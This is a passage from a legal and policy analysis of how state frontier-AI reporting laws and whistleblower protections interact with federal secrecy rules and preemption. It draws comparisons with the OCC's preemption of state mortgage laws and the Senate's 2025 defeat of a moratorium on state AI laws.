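The company might go unpunished for a different lie, such as telling reporters that it had built nothing special for the White House. That statement wouldn't be about catastrophic risk or the framework. California could try its older law on unfair business practices, as it has against OpenAI. Silence would violate neither ban unless it made another statement misleading.

### What federal secrecy rules block

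Classification limits who may see information. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that others produced for it. A model built under a federal contract could easily qualify, while a company's independent research usually wouldn't. Officials may not classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, but the executive branch mostly enforces this rule itself.

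Once the project was classified, an employee who described it to a state official could face prosecution. The official would need a federal security clearance to receive the details lawfully, and the executive branch decides who gets one. The state could still investigate using unclassified evidence, such as the company's public claims, its invoices or the absence of a transparency report.

The state secrets privilege lets the federal government withhold evidence in court if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures, and critics found little in it about secret equipment.

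A developer can't invoke the privilege. The head of a federal department has to claim it formally, and a judge decides whether to accept the claim. If the judge accepts it, the state can still use other evidence, although courts sometimes dismiss a case they can't try without exposing secrets. The privilege doesn't prevent a state from receiving a report or holding a hearing.

Intergovernmental immunity protects federal operations from state control. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank, and states have since been unable to regulate the federal government directly. They also can't treat its contractors worse than other companies. California therefore couldn't order the president's office to stop using the model, or write a reporting law only for developers with federal contracts. It might not even be able to order the company to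 stop supplying the model. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against California's ban on privately run immigration detention centers because it would have given the state control over a federal operation.

A general reporting duty is easier to defend. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld a state rule that made liquor suppliers file monthly reports on what they shipped to military bases. The rule regulated the suppliers, and the military could still buy liquor. State AI reporting laws likewise regulate developers and leave the federal government free to use the developers' models. A court could distinguish the cases, though, because neither the military nor its suppliers were trying to keep the liquor shipments secret.

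The closest precedent for a state investigating a company's secret help to a federal agency is a dispute that the states lost. In 2006, newspapers reported that telephone companies had given the National Security Agency (NSA) their customers' calling records. Officials in several states, including New Jersey, Maine and Missouri, demanded information from the companies, and the Justice Department sued to stop them. In 2007 a federal judge declined to hold that the Constitution barred the inquiries outright. In 2008 Congress barred states from investigating a communications provider's alleged help to an intelligence agency or requiring its disclosure, and in 2009 the judge ruled for the federal government.

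The 2008 law's definition of a provider includes companies that offer computer processing to the public over a network, which could describe a developer with a popular chatbot. If the president routed the contract through an intelligence agency, federal lawyers could argue that Congress had already barred states from asking about it. That would be a new use of the law, and the argument wouldn't work if the developer dealt only with the president's political staff, who aren't part of an intelligence agency.

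### What an employee could report

The developer would probably send the state nothing useful, so the state would most likely learn of the system from an employee. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered" employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft protected any employee, but the legislature narrowed it. Under the final text, a safety researcher who discovered the arrangement would have the special protection, but an engineer who trained the model to be loyal or an accountant who noticed the contract generally would not.

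A covered employee may report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix it. The list doesn't include journalists, legislators, other states, or even the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities create a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's reporting and transparency rules. The first would be hard to argue, because the whistleblower section repeats the exclusion for lawful federal activity. The missing transparency report would help with the second, because an employee who reasonably believed that the company should have published one could disclose its absence, even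 if a court later decided that the contract exception applied.

Employees outside the covered group can rely on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, an older law. It protects people who report to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a violation of state or federal law. An engineer could use it to report that the president's staff were using the model for illegal surveillance. SB 53 preserves these rights and bars frontier developers from making covered employees sign them away.

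A covered employee who suffers retaliation has a fairly strong position in court. A judge can temporarily stop the retaliation, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a firing, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. The channel would be useful if the chief executive had acted alone, but much less so if the board had approved the deal.

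New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law, which protects reports to public bodies about lawbreaking or serious danger to the public. Illinois uses California's definition of a covered employee, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state also has stronger requirements for internal reporting.

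All these protections are much weaker when the work is classified. A state can forbid a company to fire a whistleblower, but it can't stop federal prosecutors from charging the whistleblower with disclosing secrets. To report lawfully, a contractor at an intelligence agency usually starts with an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside the agency, and may then go to the congressional intelligence committees.

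The executive can obstruct that route as well. In 2019 an intelligence official complained about a call between President Trump and Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. The committees learned from the inspector general that it existed.

An employee on a classified project could still try to report unclassified facts, such as the company's failure to carry out a risk review it had promised. If the model's existence were secret, even this could be dangerous without advice from a lawyer with a security clearance.

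### What a state could do with the knowledge

Suppose an employee gives California's attorney general unclassified evidence of the arrangement. The attorney general could sue the developer over the missing transparency report or a false statement about its framework. The federal government would probably ask to join the case, move it to a federal court and claim the state secrets privilege. Even if the state lost, the public could learn from its complaint that the model existed, unless a judge sealed it. That disclosure would matter more than the fine to a company worth billions.

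The legislature could hold hearings and subpoena the company's executives, though they might refuse to answer questions about classified work. It would have much more trouble getting testimony from federal officials, because federal agencies can forbid their staff to testify and state courts generally can't force them. State legislators who disclosed a secret would risk federal prosecution. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, but in *United States v. Gillock* (1980) the Supreme Court refused to give a state senator a similar privilege in a federal criminal case.

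This makes Congress an especially useful recipient. At a subcommittee meeting in 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court later held that he couldn't be prosecuted for it. Congress can also demand documents from the president's office, cut off money for the project or begin an impeachment. SB 53 lets California's attorney general send covered employees' reports to "the federal government", which naturally includes Congress, so the state wouldn't have to go through the executive. A single member could make the matter public, but a subpoena usually needs the support of the majority party, which may be the president's.

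California could also alert other states, whose attorneys general often investigate companies together. SB 53 does not list other states as recipients of employee reports or incident reports, so California's attorney general could share a public court filing more freely than the original tip. New York can share incident reports and internal-use summaries more widely, but in this case it might have neither.

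### The NSA and the pause in cryptography research

A real episode in late 2026 shows how much federal officials and developers can do together without triggering the state laws. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

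*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the talks had begun by the summer and stayed secret for months. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei wasn't sure that all the companies had agreed. A Reuters story, reprinted in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request.

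Only California's reporting law was in force at the time, and it probably didn't require an incident report. The companies have described no injury, theft of model weights or deception by a model. The findings don't easily count as a catastrophic risk either, because a model that helps a person break encryption is neither helping with a weapon of mass destruction nor carrying out an attack on its own.

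The NSA's tests probably didn't require a transparency report either, because giving someone a model mainly for evaluation isn't deployment. The companies may have had to send California an internal-use summary if they had assessed the chance that their own agents would use such weaknesses to attack other systems without supervision. These summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell whether either company sent one that mentioned the subject.

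These accounts contain no evidence of a corrupt bargain. The companies brought the findings to the government, and the NSA publicly urged organizations to change their encryption. Publishing the methods early could have helped criminals and foreign spies, and security researchers often delay disclosure for this reason. But states hold tax and health records protected by encryption, and could have used an early warning. A short notice to replace older systems sooner would have been enough, without any details that could help an attacker.

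The wider federal review of models is harder for states to see. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government handled the encryption problem sensibly. None of the three state laws requires developers to report that a federal agency has blocked one of their models.

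The secrecy may increase. The Jerusalem Post reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for AI company staff who do sensitive cryptography work, and a rule that would let the agency see important findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. More clearances could protect dangerous research from theft, but they would also prevent more employees from telling a state what they know. Reuters couldn't establish whether the NSA intends to make these rules formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

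## State mortgage laws and the federal bank regulator, 1999 to 2010

States have fought a federal agency over how to regulate an industry before. From 1999 they passed laws against abusive mortgage lending. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that charters and supervises national banks, exempted those banks from most of these laws. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises and competes with the states to charter banks, so it had a reason to please them. Unlike an executive branch complicit with AI developers, it acted openly and argued its case in public.

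### North Carolina and Georgia

In predatory lending, a lender profits from terms that hurt the borrower, such as excessive fees, heavy penalties for paying off a loan early, or payments the borrower can't afford. It was a particular problem in subprime lending, which serves people with poor credit. A 1994 federal law restricted only the most expensive mortgages, and lenders could avoid it by charging slightly less. Engel and McCoy (2012), in *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection*, write that Congress then failed to act throughout the subprime boom, so states and cities passed their own laws and lenders organized against them.

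North Carolina passed the first state law in 1999. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) reports that by the end of 2007, 25 states and the District of Columbia had laws modeled on the federal one, although eight of those states covered only loans that federal law already covered.

Georgia's 2002 law was among the strictest. It could make an investor who bought a mortgage liable for the original lender's violations. Lenders sold many of their mortgages to investors, and in January 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's announced that it would not rate securities containing loans covered by the law. The legislature weakened the law that March.

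National City, a national bank, still wanted an exemption for itself and its subsidiaries, including the subprime lender First Franklin. The OCC granted it in August 2003 with its *Preemption Determination and Order* (2003). According to Mortgage Daily, Comptroller John D. Hawke called evidence of predatory lending by national banks "virtually non-existent" and said the victims he had met had borrowed through finance companies or loan brokers.

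### The 2004 rules

In January 2004 the OCC extended the exemption to national banks across the country with two rules. Under the first, a bank could ignore state laws that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" its lending, unless Congress had provided otherwise. This removed state limits on loan terms and state licensing and disclosure requirements, but left general laws on contracts, fraud and crime in place. The second rule barred states from inspecting national banks or bringing enforcement actions against them, even under state laws that still applied. The OCC's bulletin *Preemption and Visitorial Powers* (2004) explained that both rules also covered the banks' operating subsidiaries. These included mortgage companies that states were used to supervising.

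The OCC added two federal standards. National banks could not make consumer loans based mainly on what they would recover by foreclosing, and they could not engage in unfair or deceptive practices.

Objections came from both parties. At a January 2004 hearing (House Committee on Financial Services, *Congressional Review of OCC Preemption*, 2004), the Republican subcommittee chair, Sue Kelly, complained that the agency had finalized the rules two weeks before Congress returned from recess, even though she had asked it to wait for hearings. Iowa's attorney general, Tom Miller, spoke for the National Association of Attorneys General and called the rules "a dagger in the heart of Federalism". He said the foreclosure standard reflected a misunderstanding of the business, because most predatory lenders made their money from borrowers who stayed in their homes and kept paying. He also thought an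 agency that competed with states for bank charters shouldn't decide how much state law to displace.

His worry about charters was reasonable. Representative Carolyn Maloney had heard that more than a dozen large subsidiaries planned to leave state supervision once the rules took effect. Ding and colleagues report that JPMorgan Chase and HSBC later switched to national charters.

Other members of the committee defended the OCC. Representative Bob Ney argued that a growing patchwork of state and local laws would raise the cost of borrowing and make credit harder to get. The OCC's chief counsel, Julie Williams, testified that the preemption rule did not stop states from enforcing their laws against discrimination. The following year the OCC relied on the second rule when it went to court to stop New York from enforcing its anti-discrimination laws.

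The rules took effect on schedule on February 12, 2004, despite opposition from the states. Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general at the time, later wrote that all 50 states had opposed them, in an article excerpted in Consumerist's *NY Governor On The Mortgage Meltdown* (2008). In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked state officials what had changed. Most of those it contacted said the rules had limited what they could do for consumers and had made national banks less responsive to their inquiries, though some still had good working relationships with the banks.

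### Watters and Cuomo

The Supreme Court first sided with the banks. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), Michigan's financial regulator wanted to keep supervising Wachovia's mortgage subsidiary. The Court ruled five to three that a national bank's subsidiary did not have to register with the state or submit to its supervision (WilmerHale, *Supreme Court Holds Federal Law Preempts State Regulation*). The OCC (2007) welcomed the decision as freeing these companies from "state licensing, reporting, and visitorial regimes". Visitorial powers let a government supervise a corporation and inspect its records.

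The next case began when New York suspected racial discrimination in mortgage lending. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to publish data about their loans, including borrowers' race. According to Howe's *Opinion Recap*, New York used public data to identify several national banks that seemed to be making a disproportionate number of high-interest loans to minority borrowers. In 2005 Spitzer asked the banks for nonpublic records, and the OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop him.

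In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that New York could sue a national bank to enforce a valid state law. The OCC had conceded that the state's ban on discrimination still applied but insisted that the state couldn't enforce it. "The bark remains, but the bite does not," Justice Antonin Scalia wrote of this position in the majority opinion. But the Court also held that the attorney general could not demand a bank's records with a subpoena issued on his own authority. He would have to file a lawsuit, survive a motion to dismiss, and then ask for documents under a judge's supervision.

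A state therefore needed some evidence before it could look for more. New York could have met that condition because the loan data was public, but a state with no outside source of information would have gained little from its right to sue.

### The Dodd-Frank Act

After the financial crisis, Congress restored much of the state authority over national banks that the OCC had preempted. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, a state consumer finance law is preempted if it discriminates against national banks, if it prevents or significantly interferes with the exercise of their powers, or if another federal law preempts it. To preempt state laws for interfering with banks' powers, the OCC must now judge them case by case rather than by broad category, support its decision with substantial evidence, and consult the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before applying a decision to similar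 laws in other states.

The act also reversed the result of *Watters* by making banks' subsidiaries obey state law like any other company. It wrote into statute the right to sue that *Cuomo* had recognized, and it let state attorneys general enforce the new bureau's rules against national banks. The act is a form of floor preemption because states may give consumers more protection than it does.

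The OCC didn't retreat very far. In 2011 it dropped the phrase "obstruct, impair, or condition" but kept most of the exemptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law* notes that the OCC has reaffirmed its broad view of preemption since the act. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court was still explaining to lower courts how to decide when a state law interferes too much with a national bank's powers.

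### Whether preemption made loans worse

The rules freed some lenders from state law but not others, so researchers could compare the two groups. Ding and colleagues studied about 1.1 million subprime and other nonprime mortgages that lenders made between 2002 and 2006 and sold to investors. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments between December 2006 and December 2008.

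The researchers first compared national banks' loans in states with strong lending laws to national banks' loans in states without them, before and after the 2004 rules. Housing markets were changing at the same time, so they used independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law, as a comparison group. They also adjusted for borrowers' credit scores, loan size relative to home value, local unemployment and house prices.

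For fixed-rate refinancing, in which a homeowner replaces an old mortgage with a new one, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were at first 0.653 times as high in states with a strong law as in states without one. For loans made in 2004, after the rules, this ratio was 0.864, about 32% higher. The ratio for independent companies rose by about 10%. Relative to independent companies, the ratio for national banks, which no longer had to follow state law, therefore rose by about 20% (1.32 / 1.10 = 1.20).

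The other types of loan don't show this effect. In the table, a number above 1 means national banks' loans got worse relative to independent companies' loans.

| Type of loan | Made in 2004 | Made in 2005 or 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Refinance, fixed rate | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Refinance, adjustable rate | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Home purchase, fixed rate | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| Home purchase, adjustable rate | 0.77 | 0.69 |

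Ding and colleagues suggest that preemption mattered less for home purchase loans because state laws restricted them less. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why adjustable-rate refinance loans, which outnumbered the fixed-rate ones, show almost no effect. The 20% figure comes from the fixed-rate refinance loans, which were only about a sixth of the sample. The sample also leaves out any loan that had ended before December 2006, including those already foreclosed.

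The journal version, published two years later, adds to the uncertainty. In *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012) call their results most robust for adjustable-rate refinance loans, the type for which the 2010 report had found almost no effect. They describe the findings as initial evidence that preemption may increase defaults.

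The evidence that banks changed the loans they offered is somewhat more consistent. In states with strong laws, 11% of national banks' fixed-rate refinance loans had at least one risky feature before the rules, such as a prepayment penalty or a large final payment. In 2005 and 2006, 29% did. Such loans became more common everywhere, but for both kinds of refinancing, the odds of a risky feature rose faster at national banks in these states than at independent companies. These figures don't adjust for differences between borrowers.

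*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2015) compares counties where national banks had a large share of the market with counties where they had a small share. It finds that the 2004 rules expanded lending, which contributed to a local boom and then a bust in house prices.

### The OCC's defense

In February 2008 Spitzer, by then governor, accused the OCC of helping to cause the mortgage crisis. Comptroller John Dugan replied that national banks "were not the problem" and that the worst loans came from brokers and lenders that only the states regulated (OCC, 2008). HousingWire quotes him as saying that predatory lenders had avoided national banks "like the plague".

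Ding and colleagues' figures partly support Dugan. Among adjustable-rate refinance loans made in strong-law states in 2005 and 2006, about 18% of those from national banks defaulted, compared with 29% of those from independent companies. The independent companies' loans defaulted just as often in states without strong laws. These raw rates don't adjust for differences between the two groups of states' housing markets, but they give little sign that state law was restraining the lenders it still covered.

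However, the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, cites an earlier study in which national banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9% in 2004 to 20% in 2007 in states that had previously held them to stricter laws. The collapse of independent lenders in 2007 probably caused part of that increase. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, rejected Dugan's account. Common Dreams' *Trump's New Bank Regulator* (2017) reports that the commission concluded the OCC's policy had ended up "preventing adequate protection for borrowers".

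The OCC also pointed to its own enforcement. In *Federal Preemption of State and Local Fair Lending and Mortgage Lending Laws* (2010), it listed three cases in which it had made banks set aside money for customers: $300 million from Providian in 2000, $14 million from Laredo National Bank and its subsidiary in 2005, and $125 million from Wachovia in 2008. Of these, only the Laredo case concerned mortgages.

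### How far the comparison with AI holds

The mortgage dispute suggests that a state's powers to collect information are easier to lose than its power to sue. *Watters* ended state supervision of banks' subsidiaries, and *Cuomo* let states sue banks but not inspect their records. State AI reporting laws are mostly meant to collect information. If Congress gave one federal agency the sole right to inspect AI developers and demand reports from them, states might keep their bans on false statements but lose the incident reports they would use to decide when to sue.

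Regaining such powers can also take years. The OCC's rules took effect a month after publication. New York needed four years in court to win back the right to sue, and Congress took more than six years to narrow the rules, by which time millions of families had faced foreclosure.

But the OCC had a much stronger legal position than the White House has on AI. It was interpreting the National Bank Act of 1864, which expressly limits who may inspect a national bank, and other statutes gave it power to make rules. The banks had also chosen to operate under federal charters, which frontier AI developers don't have. No comparable statute supports the executive order against state AI laws, though federal agencies may claim authority under existing laws.

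The states were also in a stronger position then. They licensed and examined mortgage companies, and their attorneys general had experience suing them. In 2002 the states won a settlement of up to $484 million from Household International, a finance company. Borrowers who were losing their homes could complain to state officials, and public data could reveal a pattern that no single borrower would notice. An incident inside an AI developer may produce neither complaints nor public data.

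If Congress displaced the state AI laws, the public's loss would also be much harder to measure. Ding and colleagues had more than a million loans and a comparison group, and they still could not settle how much harm preemption did. The few large frontier AI developers offer the same models in every state, and serious incidents are rare.

The argument that real estate is local helped the states in 2004, but the same reasoning could hurt them on AI. It was one of Representative Barney Frank's reasons for opposing the OCC's rules, but he had recently supported preemption for credit reporting because lenders give credit nationally. AI is closer to credit reporting than to real estate in this respect, so states can't claim, as they could with mortgages, that the business is local.

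## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and its defeat in the Senate

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. Senators rewrote the ban three times in June, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill.

None of the three state reporting laws had been enacted when the Senate voted. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, but the governor hadn't signed it. SB 53 was still mainly a bill about whistleblowers and public computing, and Senator Wiener added its reporting duties days after the vote. But every version of the moratorium would have covered future state laws as well as existing ones.

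### The House's ten-year ban

The ban was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending changes. The House passed the package 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The ban's text, reproduced in Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have passed a reporting law, but they couldn't have fined a developer for ignoring it.

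The ban had exceptions for laws that made AI easier to deploy, but not for laws that imposed a "documentation" duty on AI alone, as frontier reporting laws do. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found no support in the text for some supporters' claim that the ban spared general laws, such as those against fraud. The drafters joined the conditions for an exception with "and", so on a literal reading a general law qualified only if its main purpose was also to help AI spread.

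Two details of the moratorium might have left states some room to require reporting. The House exempted any provision whose violation "carries a criminal penalty". SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on civil penalties, but a state could have made it a crime to conceal an incident. The ban also covered only AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", so a state could have argued that it did not cover a model used only inside its developer's offices. The state would probably have lost that argument, because courts interpret interstate commerce broadly.

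### Why the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, so they were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets certain budget bills pass with a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps unrelated policy out of these bills. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change can't be "merely incidental" to the provision's other effects. A provision that fails this test can stay only if it is a necessary condition of one that passes.

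The House had paired its ban on state AI laws with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems. Weil thought nobody could seriously call the ban a necessary condition of that spending. In 2021 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, had found that a minimum wage increase broke it even though the increase would have had large effects on the budget.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, offered a new version on June 5. It moved the $500 million to a federal broadband program and let states spend the program's money on AI infrastructure as well. A state that enforced AI laws could receive no further money from the program, according to the text in Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). The text also kept a flat ban on enforcement. The Center for American Progress,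 a left-leaning think tank, argues in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that this version would have bound every state whether or not it took the money. Cruz also dropped the exception for criminal penalties, which put at risk laws such as Utah's ban on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Axios (2025) reported that later in June, Cruz renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and the parliamentarian approved it. The pause still lasted ten years, but it now bound only states that accepted some of the new $500 million. California could have kept its AI laws by refusing the money. California's share of the program's original $42.45 billion was about $1.9 billion, so a similar share of the new money would have been about $20 million.

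Accepting the new AI grants could have put a state's existing broadband funding at risk. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, point to a clause that would have let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the pause, without specifying that this meant only the new funds. A state could have accepted a small grant, broken the pause by accident and lost its entire broadband award. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* calls the AI program "optional", but Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the commerce secretary could force states to take part by refusing to approve their broadband plans.

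Bullock and Arnold also concluded that companies could probably enforce the moratorium themselves, as airlines have enforced the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 against states. A developer that didn't want to file an incident report could have asked a court to block the state law. A later president who welcomed state reporting couldn't have prevented such a lawsuit.

### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

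Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most prominent Republican opponent of the moratorium. She wanted to protect child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to imitate a performer's voice. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a version that shortened the pause to five years and let states keep enforcing several kinds of general law. Those named in the US Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program* included laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and people's rights over their own name, image and voice.

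These laws had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Almost all of the ELVIS Act's burden falls on AI companies, so Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought the compromise would probably fail to protect it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, dismissed this worry in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It expected states to stretch the exception for general laws so they could keep regulating AI. Courts would have had to settle the question, and a state might have spent much of the five years waiting for an answer.

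Frontier reporting laws were not on the list and couldn't have qualified as general laws. States would have kept more of their older powers. California, for example, might have relied on its Unfair Competition Law, as Attorney General Bonta later did against OpenAI, though the company could have argued that the burden was undue. A state that took the money might still have been able to sue a developer for misleading the public, but it couldn't have required the incident reports that would help it discover the deception.

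| Version | Length | States bound | Effect on a law like SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | 10 years | All | No enforcement, unless the state makes violations a crime |
| Senate, June 5 | 10 years | Apparently all, with loss of broadband money as a penalty | No enforcement |
| Senate, late June | 10 years | Those that accept part of the new $500 million | No enforcement in those states |
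| Blackburn-Cruz, June 29 | 5 years | Those that accept part of the new $500 million | No enforcement in those states, but general consumer laws are safer |

### How the deal collapsed and what the vote measured

Blackburn abandoned the compromise on the night of June 30. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass its own online safety and privacy laws before blocking state ones. She and Cantwell then proposed striking the whole AI section from the bill.

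Cruz withdrew the compromise without a vote and, after 4 a.m. on July 1, joined 98 other senators in voting to remove his own provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

Support for state AI laws was much weaker than the 99 votes suggest. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). He had a reason to exaggerate, but Jim Steyer, whose group Common Sense Media opposed the moratorium, also said that hours earlier it had looked as though it might survive. Once the deal collapsed, Republicans who favored the moratorium had little to gain by voting for a losing provision that many Republican governors disliked.

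Opponents of the moratorium might have won without Blackburn, but by a much smaller margin than 99 to one. Four days before the vote, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that most of the 47 Democrats appeared to oppose the provision, and named four Republicans among its strongest critics: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. If every Democrat and all four Republicans had voted to remove it, they would have had 51 votes. Without Blackburn they would have had 50, and an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it. Susan Collins of Maine also backed the final amendment, and her vote could have brought the total back to 51.

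The House vote is also a poor measure of opinion on the moratorium, because members were voting on a package of more than 1,000 pages that was mostly about taxes and spending. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the package, said in June that she hadn't known it included the moratorium.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters' main argument was that a patchwork of state rules would force developers to build separate versions of their models or follow the strictest rule everywhere. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz at a May hearing that he found it very difficult to imagine complying with 50 sets of regulations. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made a constitutional argument to Fortune (2025), saying that AI crosses state borders and the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce.

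Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, two of Trump's technology advisers, also supported it. Smaller companies also complained about compliance costs. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, acknowledges that this complaint may have been valid. A large company can pay lawyers to follow 50 legislatures more easily than a start-up can.

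Supporters also warned that state rules would help China overtake the United States. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group that Meta backs, said a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow American companies down. That could be true of strict rules on how developers build or release models, but a short report to a state office after an incident would hardly affect competition with China.

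Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, opposed the moratorium but took the concerns behind it seriously. He writes that early rules can lock a new technology into a bad path, and that a divided Congress may struggle to displace harmful state laws one at a time. He also considers frontier AI development largely a matter of interstate commerce, and thinks that in an ideal world the federal government would be its main regulator.

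The patchwork of state AI laws was much smaller than the moratorium's supporters implied. Most of the more than 1,000 AI-related laws that R Street described as "popping up" across the country were bills. Stanford researchers counted 131 AI laws enacted in 43 states since 2016, according to The Markup. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that the advocacy group Public Citizen had counted at least 200 laws that the moratorium would have blocked, including rules on self-driving cars. Bullock found that the state laws in effect in late 2025 placed no significant burden on AI developers. The Center for American Progress says that technology companies had often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them the uniform rules they now wanted.

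### The case against a ban with no replacement

Opponents objected most strongly that Congress would remove state protections without adding any of its own. Congress had deregulated by preemption before, as Bullock acknowledges. The Airline Deregulation Act loosened federal control of fares and routes and also barred state control, but it left in place state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licenses. Congress has also displaced state requirements for medical devices very broadly, but it had built a detailed federal system to regulate those devices. The AI moratorium would have blocked state laws very broadly without creating any federal rules.

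Bullock compares the moratorium to a ban on state electricity laws in the industry's early years. Americans began to use electricity at home in the 1880s, but it was 1935 before Congress gave a federal agency control over interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have worked out that division at the start, because power plants then had to be within a few miles of their customers. A ban on state rules would also have left federal officials to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines.

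Concern for child safety gave the campaign against the moratorium much of its emotional force. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity".

Republican state officials also defended their own authority. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led Republican governors in a letter opposing the moratorium. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. In Texas, which had just passed a broad AI law, Republican State Senator Angela Paxton called Cruz's provision "federal overreach".

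The rest of the coalition ranged from the Teamsters union and the NAACP to the National Association of Evangelicals. Tying the ban to broadband funding brought in more critics, because advocates could warn rural states that they might lose that money. Adam Thierer of R Street, who had first proposed a moratorium in 2024, thought the ban failed because of Republicans' hostility to large technology companies (R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*).

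### How much of the opposition concerned frontier reporting

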